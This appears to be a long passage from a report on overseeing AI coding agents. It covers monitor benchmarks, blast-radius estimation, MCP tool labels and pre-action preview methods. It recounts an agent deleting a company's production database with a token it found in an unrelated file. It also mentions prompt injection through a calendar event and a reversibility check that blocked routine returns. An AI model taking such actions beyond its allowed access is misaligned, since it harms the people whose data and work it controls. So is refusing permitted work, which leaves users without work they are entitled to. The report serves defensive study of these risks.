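| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.501 → 0.569 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.368 → 0.409 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
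| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.459 → 0.469 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.171 → 0.360 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.497 → 0.603 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.498 → 0.581 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph helped every model find evidence, but the gains were smaller on FeedbackTrace, the only subset that uses records of an agent's actions. Even with the graph, the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61 of 100 sessions. The models ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so these scores may understate what they can do.

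For three of the models, Sun and colleagues checked every case where the monitor failed on FeedbackTrace, and its input always contained the relevant events. Organising the evidence better probably won't fix these failures on its own, because the monitor also has to identify why a decision matters to the user.

False alarms are also a problem. In a separate test with 50 sessions that warranted a warning and 50 that didn't, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second, a large improvement over the 46% and 36% it flagged without the graph. But if only 50 of 1,000 ordinary sessions warranted a warning, the same rates would produce 27 useful warnings and 152 false ones, and users might soon stop reading them. Even with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84% of the sessions that didn't need a warning.

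AgentMonBench measures almost nothing about human judgement. People reviewed its reference answers, which come partly from users' real objections, but nobody tested whether seeing the graph or the monitor's findings helped people make better decisions.

The closest evidence comes from five research tasks that the researchers adapted from documented failures and gave to Codex, once with an EBG-based review and once without. In one task, 8 of 80 extra training examples came from the data meant for testing the model, which inflated the model's score. Without the review, Codex recommended the version with the extra examples. With the review, it found the leak, told the user and kept the original version. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. However, the review also included instructions on when to stop and what to check, so these cases don't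 show how much the graph itself contributed.

### Explaining a command before it runs

A record of effects exists only after an action has run, so it can't help someone decide whether to approve a permission prompt. Some coding agents can explain a pending command on request, but they have to base the explanation on the command, the conversation and anything the model looks up first.

This should help most with commands that are merely hard to read. For the long script in the earlier Codex example, an explanation could be "Replaces every 'hello' with 'replaced' in `../foo` and overwrites the file", which takes a few seconds to read. For `python3 setup.py`, a model that hasn't opened the script can say little more than "Runs the project's setup script", which adds almost nothing to the command. For the branch deletion, an explanation could point out that the branches are on the server, but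 not that one of them holds a colleague's unfinished work.

There is little evidence on whether explanations improve people's decisions. Neither Anthropic's test with planted commands nor Yan's study compared the same actions with and without an explanation, and the clearer display in the last Magentic-UI experiment didn't help people catch more errors. A study that does compare them should include some wrong explanations, since a person who relies on the explanation instead of the command could approve an action they would otherwise have questioned.

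## What blast radius means and how to estimate it

Engineers use "blast radius" in two senses. One is everything an agent could change with its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that identify it to other systems). The other is what a particular action would change if it ran now. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, addresses the first when it recommends narrow access to data and tools to limit the potential impact of a rogue action. Anthropic means the second when it describes an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test resource.

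An agent's credentials set an upper bound on its blast radius. This bound stays the same until someone changes the permissions, so a security team can work it out before the agent starts. For example, an agent whose token can delete every branch on a server could do so even when its task is to correct a spelling mistake.

What an action would change depends on the state of the system. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to the last version saved in Git, which can destroy a day's work but has no effect if nothing has been edited since. Anthropic therefore now gives its action reviewer the repository's current status before such a command runs. The reviewer also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination, because a push that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another.

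Let R be the set of things the agent's credentials can change, and let E(a, s) be the set of things that action a changes directly when the system is in state s. E(a, s) lies inside R only if R accounts for every credential the agent can get, and agents sometimes find credentials that nobody meant to give them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that held its customers' bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion on X the next day.

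The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane said the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the token it needed to do this in an unrelated file. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

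Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, including the command itself. Apart from the server's address and the token, it consisted of this:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

Railway's API uses a query language in which "mutation" is the standard word for any request that changes something. A programmer can see that the call deletes a volume, but not whether the volume holds live bookings or test data, or whether it also contains the backups.

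The agent later told Crane it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action, but nothing in the call would have contradicted such a guess.

At first Crane thought he had lost three months of bookings. Information Age reports that the newer backups were in the same volume as the database, and the latest one he could recover was three months old. But Railway also keeps backups at another site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters. Its CEO told Leib that the company restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. By then the disruption had lasted more than a day.

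Another Railway customer had made a similar mistake on 13 April. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, the customer explains that two volumes were attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. The customer deleted one with the same `volumeDelete` call, but it held the production data. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through Railway's dashboard.

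Whether a deletion could be reversed depended on how the customer requested it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, so the same call now has a much smaller blast radius.

### The parts of an action's blast radius

To estimate what an action could damage, a reviewer needs five kinds of information. For the PocketOS deletion, they would have been:

| Part | Question | PocketOS |
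|---|---|---|
| Objects touched | What will the action change directly? | One volume, which the call identified only by a code |
| Value | What would it cost to lose them? | The live booking data of a whole company |
| Dependencies | What else would fail or disappear? | The rental firms' bookings, and the backups in the same volume |
| Reversibility | How much could someone restore, and at what cost? | Nothing through the API, but apparently everything from Railway's other site |
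| Time to notice | When would someone see the damage? | Almost at once, since Crane says he alerted Railway's CEO within 10 minutes |

Even the first part can be uncertain. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the cluster job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Correctly describing the operation as cancelling one job wouldn't have helped a reviewer who didn't know whose job it was.

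The parts also affect one another. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the backup survives the deletion, and the newer PocketOS backups that Crane knew about would not have. Judging whether a deletion is reversible therefore requires knowing which copies would still exist after the command ran, not just whether there are backups.

An action can also become irreversible over time. Next Gen Operator, a newsletter about building agents, gives the example of changing a database column's data type, which someone can undo only while a backup from before the change exists. How quickly someone notices a mistake therefore matters a great deal. If an agent deletes a Railway volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the 48-hour window for restoring it has closed.

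Some actions do little direct damage but make other damage harder to notice. The newsletter describes an example from guidance that six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026, in which an agent with excessive permissions applies a software patch and also deletes the firewall's logs. Losing the logs might not interrupt anyone's work, but if an attacker got in that week, the security team would lack the record they needed to find out.

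### An illustrative score

A simple formula can combine several of these parts. It is only an illustration, not an industry standard:

B = Σ vᵢ × (1 − rᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the value of affected object i, and rᵢ is the share of that value that someone could recover. The sum covers everything the action would damage, including things that depend on its direct targets. A longer time to notice the damage lowers rᵢ.

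Suppose the agent's pattern in the branch deletion matches 40 remote branches, each containing 10 hours of work. The team has merged 31 of them into the main project, so their contents are safe. Five have copies elsewhere, from which the team could recover 90% of the work. The other four exist only on the server.

| Branches | Number | Total value | Recoverable share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
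| Merged | 31 | 310 hours | 100% | 0 hours |
| Copied elsewhere | 5 | 50 hours | 90% | 5 hours |
| Only on the server | 4 | 40 hours | 0% | 40 hours |
| All | 40 | 400 hours | | 45 hours |

The breakdown by branch is more useful than the total. Four of the 40 branches account for 40 of the 45 hours of expected loss, so the agent could keep those four and remove the other 36 with an expected loss of only five hours. A reviewer who saw only the total could allow or refuse the command but wouldn't know how to fix it.

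Now suppose the reviewer doesn't know whether the colleague who wrote those four branches still has copies on her laptop. If she does, and they would let the team recover 90% of the work, the loss from the four falls from 40 hours to 4, and the total is 9. If she doesn't, the total is still 45. With a probability p that the copies exist, the expected loss is:

B = 45 − 36p

At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 27 hours, but under these assumptions the team would actually lose either about 9 hours or about 45. The team could find out which by messaging the colleague.

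If the reviewer knows only that the pattern matches 40 branches with 10 hours of work each, the loss could be anything from 0 to 400 hours. A program can check in seconds which branches the team has merged. That check leaves only nine branches in doubt, which reduces the maximum loss to 90 hours.

The score works less well for other kinds of harm. Hours of work are a poor measure of the damage when a stranger copies a password or a customer list, because nobody can take the copy back. The expected value is also the same for a certain loss of 45 hours and a 1% chance of losing 4,500, although the larger loss might end a small company. A reviewer should therefore see the worst plausible case as well as the average.

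Next Gen Operator, a newsletter, proposes a similar approach that scores each call on reversibility, scope, the sensitivity of the target and cost. The software pauses any call that scores above a threshold and asks a person. The newsletter includes sample code for the pause but leaves readers to write the scoring function, which is the hard part. It also scores the PocketOS deletion as unrecoverable apart from the three-month-old backup, although Railway had restored the data. Pausing the call would still have been the right decision, since neither Crane nor the agent could have counted on backups they didn't know about.

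### Maps of permissions and dependencies

One way to find an agent's maximum reach is to draw a permission graph. The graph starts with every credential the agent could use, including any in files it can read. Arrows lead from each credential to the accounts and projects it opens, and from those to the databases, files and other resources inside them. The agent could reach anything the arrows lead to.

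At PocketOS, the graph would have connected a file on the user's machine to everything in the company's Railway account. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project, or even one environment within a project. The token the agent found covered the whole account. If it had been limited to staging, the agent's attempt to delete a production volume should have failed, whatever the agent had guessed.

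These tokens limit where an agent can act. According to Abdelwahab's description, they don't limit which operations it can perform there, so a project token created to manage domains might still be able to delete that project's volumes. Railway's fourth option, OAuth, lets a user grant another application more specific permissions.

Restricting an agent's access reduces what it can reach, but a person still has to know what each permitted action would do. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a Railway service with short-lived tokens and a predefined set of tools. He writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is too strong, because an agent given a tool for deleting volumes could still delete the wrong one.

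A dependency graph helps with this second problem. Its arrows lead from each object to whatever relies on it. One path from the PocketOS volume would lead to the database, then to the booking software, and then to the rental firms. Another would lead to the backups. A program can follow these arrows and list everything that a deletion would affect.

The list omits anything that is missing from the graph. Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane said he hadn't known this, so a graph he drew himself would have left out that link. An automatic scan of his systems might have found the backups but would probably have missed a rental firm that copied its bookings into a spreadsheet each night.

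Agents usually know even less about the systems they act on. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should treat what it has read or assumed about a system as a hypothesis, and test it with small exploratory actions before doing anything consequential. Checking which environment the volume was in before deleting it would have been such a test. The advice also applies to graphs, because they can be out of date by the time someone uses them.

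### Labels that tools declare about themselves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A server provides the tools, and a client, which is part of the software around the agent, calls them. Servers can attach four labels to each tool to describe its behaviour. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains them as follows:

| Label | Meaning when true | Default | What the client might do when true |
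|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the permission prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | True | Check its output for untrusted content |

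By default, a client should assume that a tool with no labels can destroy things, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. But many servers leave the labels out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The third label, idempotent, is easy to misread. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, labels its example delete tool as destructive, and also as idempotent because deleting something twice has the same result as deleting it once. The idempotent label helps a client decide whether to retry a failed call, but it doesn't mean the first call is harmless.

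All four labels are claims by whoever runs the server. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, adds that clients should never rely on labels from an untrusted server to decide whether to use a tool.

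While the labels were still a proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Part of the answer is that some false labels do more harm than others. A client that acts on a false "destructive" label shows the user an unnecessary prompt, but one that acts on a false "read-only" label may let the user lose data without any prompt. A cautious client could accept warnings from any server and reassurance only from servers it trusts, although too many false warnings would add to approval fatigue.

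Even an accurate label can't describe the blast radius of a particular call, because the server sets it once for the whole tool. A tool for deleting volumes would have the same label whether the volume was empty or held all of PocketOS's data. Labels on Railway's tools wouldn't have protected PocketOS anyway, because the agent didn't use them. It sent its request straight to Railway's API with `curl`, a general-purpose program for contacting servers.

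The risk of a tool also depends on which other tools the agent has. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a calendar tool and a tool for running code by putting malicious instructions in the description of a calendar event. An email search tool may be safe in one session and help steal data in another, even though its labels would be the same in both.

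Labels are still useful for their most common purpose, deciding when to show a prompt. But as of March 2026, no Model Context Protocol (MCP) client displayed them in the prompt itself. By July, the MCP interest group on labels had six proposals to consider, and one question before it was whether servers should be able to produce labels at run time. In principle, a server could look up the target first and warn, for example, that the volume contains a live database and its only recent backups. That would be far more informative than "destructive", but the client would still have to trust the server.

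### Severity scales

A severity scale can compare harms that have no common unit, such as a deleted file and a leaked secret. Anthropic used one when it graded flagged Claude Code sessions, and published three reference points:

| Score | Kind of harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Production-level | Deleting rows from a production database |
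| 10 | Company-wide and irreversible | Leaking a company's entire source code |

These scores rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Nothing suggests that a 10 is twice as bad as a 5, so a company can't add up the scores of several actions as it could add up hours of lost work.

The scale also combines how far the harm spreads with how reversible it is, and the two can vary separately. The PocketOS deletion affected the whole company but turned out to be reversible, so a grader might reasonably have given it a 9 or 10 on the first day and a 7 after Railway restored the data. The branch deletion probably belongs somewhere between 0 and 7, where Anthropic gives no examples, so two careful graders could easily disagree about it.

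Anthropic's model graded the sessions afterwards, when it had a record of what the agent had done. A reviewer who has to decide before a command runs can use the same scale only by predicting the result, which requires information about targets, dependencies and backups that the command doesn't contain.

Anthropic rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action on a separate 0-to-10 scale. This makes sense because a user who lists 40 branches by name and asks the agent to delete them from the server gives much clearer permission than one who asks it to "clean up old branches", but the possible damage is the same. Unrequested harm was more common with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested, so this finding doesn't depend on the choice of 7 as the threshold.

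## Previewing effects before an action runs

An effect preview shows what an action would change before the change becomes final. It provides some of the facts needed to estimate the action's blast radius. There are four main ways to produce a preview or something close to it.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The proposed change, and read access to the live system | A list of intended changes | Usually seconds or minutes | Leaves out whatever the service doesn't report |
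| Staged execution | The command, and a copy of the files | The actual changes, which wait for someone to accept them | Extra software around every file operation | Can't hold back anything that leaves the machine |
| Prediction by a model | The proposed action, recent history and safety rules | A forecast of the result and its risks | Several times as much computing | Misses risks, especially several steps ahead |
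| Reversibility check | The proposed action, the current state and a catalogue of ways to undo each operation | A score, and a way back if one exists | People have to write and maintain the catalogue | Trusts wrong or incomplete entries |

### Dry runs

A dry run reports what an operation would do without doing it. One of the best-known examples is the `terraform plan` command in Terraform, a tool for managing the servers, databases and networks that companies rent from cloud providers. Users describe the setup they want in text files. The command gets the provider's current settings for everything Terraform manages, compares them with the files, and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Terraform makes those changes only when someone runs `terraform apply`.

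Suppose a company asks an agent to move its bookings database to Europe, and the agent changes `us-east` to `eu-west` in one of these files. A diff would show a harmless-looking edit to a single line. But if the provider can't move an existing database between regions, Terraform has to delete it and create an empty one. In simplified form, the plan would look like this:

```
-/+ database "bookings" must be replaced
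      ~ region: "us-east" -> "eu-west"   (forces replacement)

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The person can now see that the edit destroys a database, but not how many bookings it holds, whether a backup exists or who relies on it. This is because Terraform tracks the database's settings, not its contents.

A plan can also be wrong. Terraform computes the plan from the current settings without having the provider test the change, so the real run can still fail halfway because of a missing permission. The plan also doesn't help if the agent calls the provider's API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

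Some dry runs show much less. Amazon's service for renting servers has a `DryRun` option that checks only whether the caller has permission for an operation. In the branch deletion, `git push --dry-run` would list the branches Git was about to delete. That would be useful if the agent had used a pattern to select the branches, but it adds almost nothing when the command already names all three.

### Staged execution

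With staged execution, nobody has to predict the result. The command really runs, but its changes go to a copy, and a person sees the difference before it becomes final. Zhong and colleagues built a Linux filesystem called YoloFS that works this way:

1. The agent runs a command. When the command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and makes the changes there. When the command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps the original.
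2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. If a command tries to open a file that the user has marked "ask", or that lies in a folder marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. Staging wouldn't help here, because nobody can undo the reading of a password.
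4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent runs a script called `evil.sh`. The command shows only the script's name, but the review lists a stranger's key added to the file that controls remote logins, a deleted security log, and a new file that will run whenever the user opens a shell.

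YoloFS also lets people write narrower permission rules than Codex's blanket approval of `sed -i`. Each rule covers a particular file or folder, regardless of which command accesses it.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a clean-up script also deleted the README file, and a code-checking tool deleted source files. They then gave the agents 112 ordinary file tasks. A program answered the permission prompts in place of a user.

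| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 ordinary tasks | Prompts per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8, left 3 for the user to review | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
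| Gemini | Did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS protected the original files in all 11 cases because it holds back every change to a file, whatever the command. More interestingly, the agent recognised and undid the damage in eight cases, although nobody had told it to look for any. In one, it saw that the code checker had deleted two files, thought this unusual for such a tool, and undid the deletions. Codex asked every time, but this counts for less because its prompts showed the command and not the damage.

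In the other three cases, the damage looked like part of the task. In one, the agent noticed that a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, but considered this normal. In another, an installer replaced the project's settings with standard ones, and the agent called them "safe and expected". The project's owner might have recognised the lost settings in a diff, but no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show how often owners would.

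The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short. A separate speed test, based on real work on the Linux kernel, ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. YoloFS took only 3.5 extra seconds to commit them, and its read and write speeds were within about 2% of the ordinary filesystem's. No one could review a list of 100,000 files, so a practical version would have to separate the files a person wrote from those a build can regenerate.

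YoloFS stages only changes to files. It wouldn't have stopped the branch deletion, because the branches were on a server and Git would still have sent the request to it.

### Prediction by a model

A language model can describe the likely result of an action without running it. Developers first used this idea mainly for testing. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023), a language model makes up the results of an agent's tool calls so that developers can look for dangerous behaviour before they release the agent. Newer systems use a world model to predict, while the agent is working, how an action will change the agent's surroundings.

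For computer-use agents, the prediction can be a written description of the next screen or an image of it. *SeerGuard* (2026), a safety system for phone agents, checks the user's instruction and then predicts the consequences of each action before it runs. *SafePred* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents on computers. Its developers argue that prediction is better for recognising long-term risks than reacting to each action. However, their analysis of failures found that the check is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the safety rules it receives.

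Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the first, the agent worked without predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and decide how to use it. In the third, each eligible action had to pass a prediction-based check before it ran, and the agent had to revise any action that failed. The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office tasks. The safety score falls when an agent oversteps limits on its tools, resources or information.

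| Model | Safety: none → optional → required | Task completion: none → optional → required |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 |

Requiring predictions made all four models safer on these tasks. On simulated household tasks, however, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for Gemini (from 20% to 33%) and fell for the other three. The check also increased the average number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) on the office tasks 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 per task to 850,000.

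Optional predictions did little to improve safety. Agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of office runs, depending on the model. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the paper's measure of safety improvement never exceeded 20%. In one run, the agent took a prediction of zero risk as permission to go ahead without checking anything else.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B with other feedback, to find out whether their content mattered:

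| Feedback before each action | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent got its best safety score when the predictions were backwards, because it completed almost nothing, so safety scores need to be read alongside completion scores. Irrelevant text also produced a higher score than a real prediction. Much of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent and making it revise its action, regardless of what the prediction contains.

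Running each action in a copy gave the agent real results instead of predictions but didn't make the agent safer. A correct preview of one action doesn't prevent harm from a later one, and the agent may ignore what it has learned. Staged execution may have the same problems, although YoloFS differs in letting the user discard everything at the end.

To test the predictions themselves, the researchers had seven models judge recorded runs, looking up to six actions ahead on the office tasks. Accuracy was a misleading measure. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags two of those and none of the safe ones. It is right about 92 actions, so its accuracy is 92%, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is only 20%. The seven models also had fairly high accuracy but missed many risks, and for several of them, recall dropped sharply beyond the first action. This casts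 some doubt on the claim that prediction is good at identifying long-term risks, though poor predictions could still be better than none.

Better predictions might not help much either. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent perfect predictions. At each step, the agent proposed three actions. The researchers saved the machine's state, tried each action, took real screenshots of the results, and restored the machine. A judge model then used the screenshots to choose an action.

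With a tutorial for the task, an agent running on Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded in 57.4% of tasks without screenshots from two steps ahead and 57.7% with them. Without a tutorial, the screenshots raised success from 47.4% to 50.6%. Written predictions from a model didn't help agents that had a tutorial, and sometimes made them perform worse.

Nguyen and colleagues used another model to sort 2,116 failed runs by cause. Most often, the agent didn't recognise whether the task was complete. In many other runs, the judge saw what each action would lead to and still chose one that made no progress. The study measured success, not safety. All its agents ran on Qwen models, so stronger models might make better use of the screenshots.

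### Checking whether an action can be undone

A reversibility check asks a narrower question than a prediction does: if this action turns out to be a mistake, is there a way back? Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, answer it with a catalogue that a person writes by hand. The catalogue describes each operation that changes something in one of five ways:

| What the catalogue records | Example | Score |
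|---|---|---|
| Another operation exactly reverses it | Locking an account, then unlocking it | w |
| The same operation can reverse it while some condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another operation reverses it at a cost | Changing a flight, then paying the difference to change back | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
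| It has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

The account example is invented, and the others come from the paper. Here w is the author's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and the loss is a number the author chooses to represent costs such as fees.

Before the agent changes anything, POLAR reads the current state from the database and looks for operations that would reverse the proposed action. If the agent proposes several actions, POLAR works backwards from the last one. The score for the whole sequence is its lowest individual score:

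score = min(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₙ)

Suppose an agent wants to change a flight, with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.05. The score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the change goes ahead. If the agent also wants to email the customer a certificate, the email scores 0, so the sequence scores min(0.855, 0) = 0 and POLAR blocks it. POLAR doesn't test reversing the actions, so a high score doesn't prove that a reversal would work.

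Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran 150 attempts for each combination of model, company and safety method. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, had its score fall from 0.66 to 0.54 on the same tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks.

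The shop results show that a system that equates "irreversible" with "harmful" can block necessary work. POLAR blocked GPT-OSS-120B 150 times when it tried to process a return and 103 times when it tried to process an exchange. Customers ask for both every day, and someone has to process them even though they can't easily be reversed.

The catalogue may explain little of the gains on the airline tasks. In one variation, POLAR accepted only exact reversals. The airline has none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the task score rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 with the full catalogue. Weaker agents may make so many wrong changes that blocking all changes helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and that a task score doesn't measure how much harm the check prevented. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

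POLAR decides without an extra model, so it adds little overhead while the agent runs. The effort goes into writing the catalogue, and the paper doesn't measure how much work that takes.

POLAR blocks a safe action if the catalogue omits a way to undo it, and may approve a harmful one if the catalogue omits an irreversible effect. For example, the entry for cancelling an order might record that the shop can place the order again, but not that cancelling releases the last item in stock to another customer. POLAR would then give the cancellation a high score because nothing in the entry lowers it.

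A catalogue entry can also be right for one way of requesting an action and wrong for another. Customers could reverse a deletion made in Railway's dashboard for a time, but they couldn't reverse the one the PocketOS agent made through the API. A catalogue based on the dashboard would have approved the agent's call.

### Preparing to undo an action

An earlier proposal, *GoEX* (2024), puts the human check after the action instead of before it. The agent acts, a person looks at the result, and the software reverses the action if the person objects. This spares people from judging commands they can't read, but it works only if the software has already saved what it needs to undo the action. For instance, GoEX could save a local copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, the paper suggests limiting the possible damage.

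The two approaches complement each other. POLAR looks for an existing way to undo an action, while GoEX creates one but doesn't determine whether the action should run. A cautious system could try to save a copy first, and block the action if the copy can't be made.

*L3M* (2026), a more recent system for running agents, saves a file's old contents before changing it. It also distinguishes effects it can fully reverse from those where it can restore only the agent's own state, because people or other systems may already have seen the result. But it puts Git pushes, which it can't undo, in the same "tame" overall risk tier as file edits because the agent's credentials limit which servers it can reach. That limit doesn't protect the branches on servers the agent is allowed to use.

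### What cryptocurrency wallets show

People who use cryptocurrency face much the same problem as people who supervise agents. A website sends a request to the user's wallet, the software that holds the keys to their money, and the user signs or refuses it, often without being able to read it. A completed transaction on the blockchain cannot be reversed.

Wallet developers have two main ways to make these requests clearer. ERC-7730, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, uses a file that gives each raw field a readable label and format. A wallet with the right file could replace a long string of code with "Allow this exchange to spend up to 100 USDC" (a digital currency tied to the dollar). Some wallets also simulate the transaction against the current state of the blockchain and show how much money would leave the account and what would arrive.

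Readable fields and simulations each show things the other misses. Readable fields explain the request, but not everything that the program receiving it will do. A simulation shows immediate results, but it may show no change in the balance when the request is for permission to spend money later, even though the user could lose everything in the account the following week.

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, studied how people decide what to sign. In a survey of 50 wallet users, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at details such as the expiry time. They then showed 30 people eight simulated requests. Twelve agreed to sign a phishing request, while only seven agreed to an ordinary transfer between blockchains. Participants rated a request for unlimited spending much riskier than one with a limit (4.3 against 2.9 out of 5), but almost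 as many agreed to sign it (12 against 13).

In the main experiment, 128 people each judged six requests. Half saw a copy of the popular MetaMask wallet's standard screen, and the others saw the same screen with a plain-language summary, highlighted details and a coloured risk label. The second group identified risky requests more accurately, felt more confident and found the task less demanding.

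This study is close to the comparison that is missing for agents' commands, but its coloured labels make the result hard to interpret. Someone who sees a red label can refuse the request without reading or understanding the summary, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the warning. Participants also had no real money at stake.

### Limits that the methods share

Some actions have effects outside the system as soon as they run. A preview can show the text of an email or the amount of a payment, but a recipient who has read the email will still know what it said, and getting a payment back may depend on the person who received it. Software can hold an outgoing message for a few minutes so the user can cancel it, but that doesn't work when the agent needs the reply to continue. For example, an agent booking a hotel can't use the confirmation number in its next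 step until the booking has gone through.

The system can also change between the preview and the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* points out that even a short delay can make a click go wrong. If a window moves just after the agent takes a screenshot, a click meant for "Cancel" may land on "Delete". In a cryptocurrency wallet, an attacker could change the program behind a request after the simulation shows a harmless result.

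The best protection is to make the action conditional on what the person saw. Terraform can save a plan and refuse to carry it out if its own record of the system has changed since, although this doesn't catch every change that someone makes outside Terraform. Git can do the same for the branch deletion:

`git push --force-with-lease=payments:4f2a91c origin :payments`

This deletes `payments` only if the branch still points to `4f2a91c`, the version the person reviewed. If a colleague has added work in the meantime, the server keeps the branch and Git reports an error.

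Many APIs have no dry run, but developers can often build a rough substitute from read-only operations. Before deleting a storage volume, for example, the software could look up the volume's name, its environment and whether it contains backups. Someone has to write such a lookup for each dangerous operation, and it shows only what is there now, so whoever reads the result still has to work out what the operation would do.

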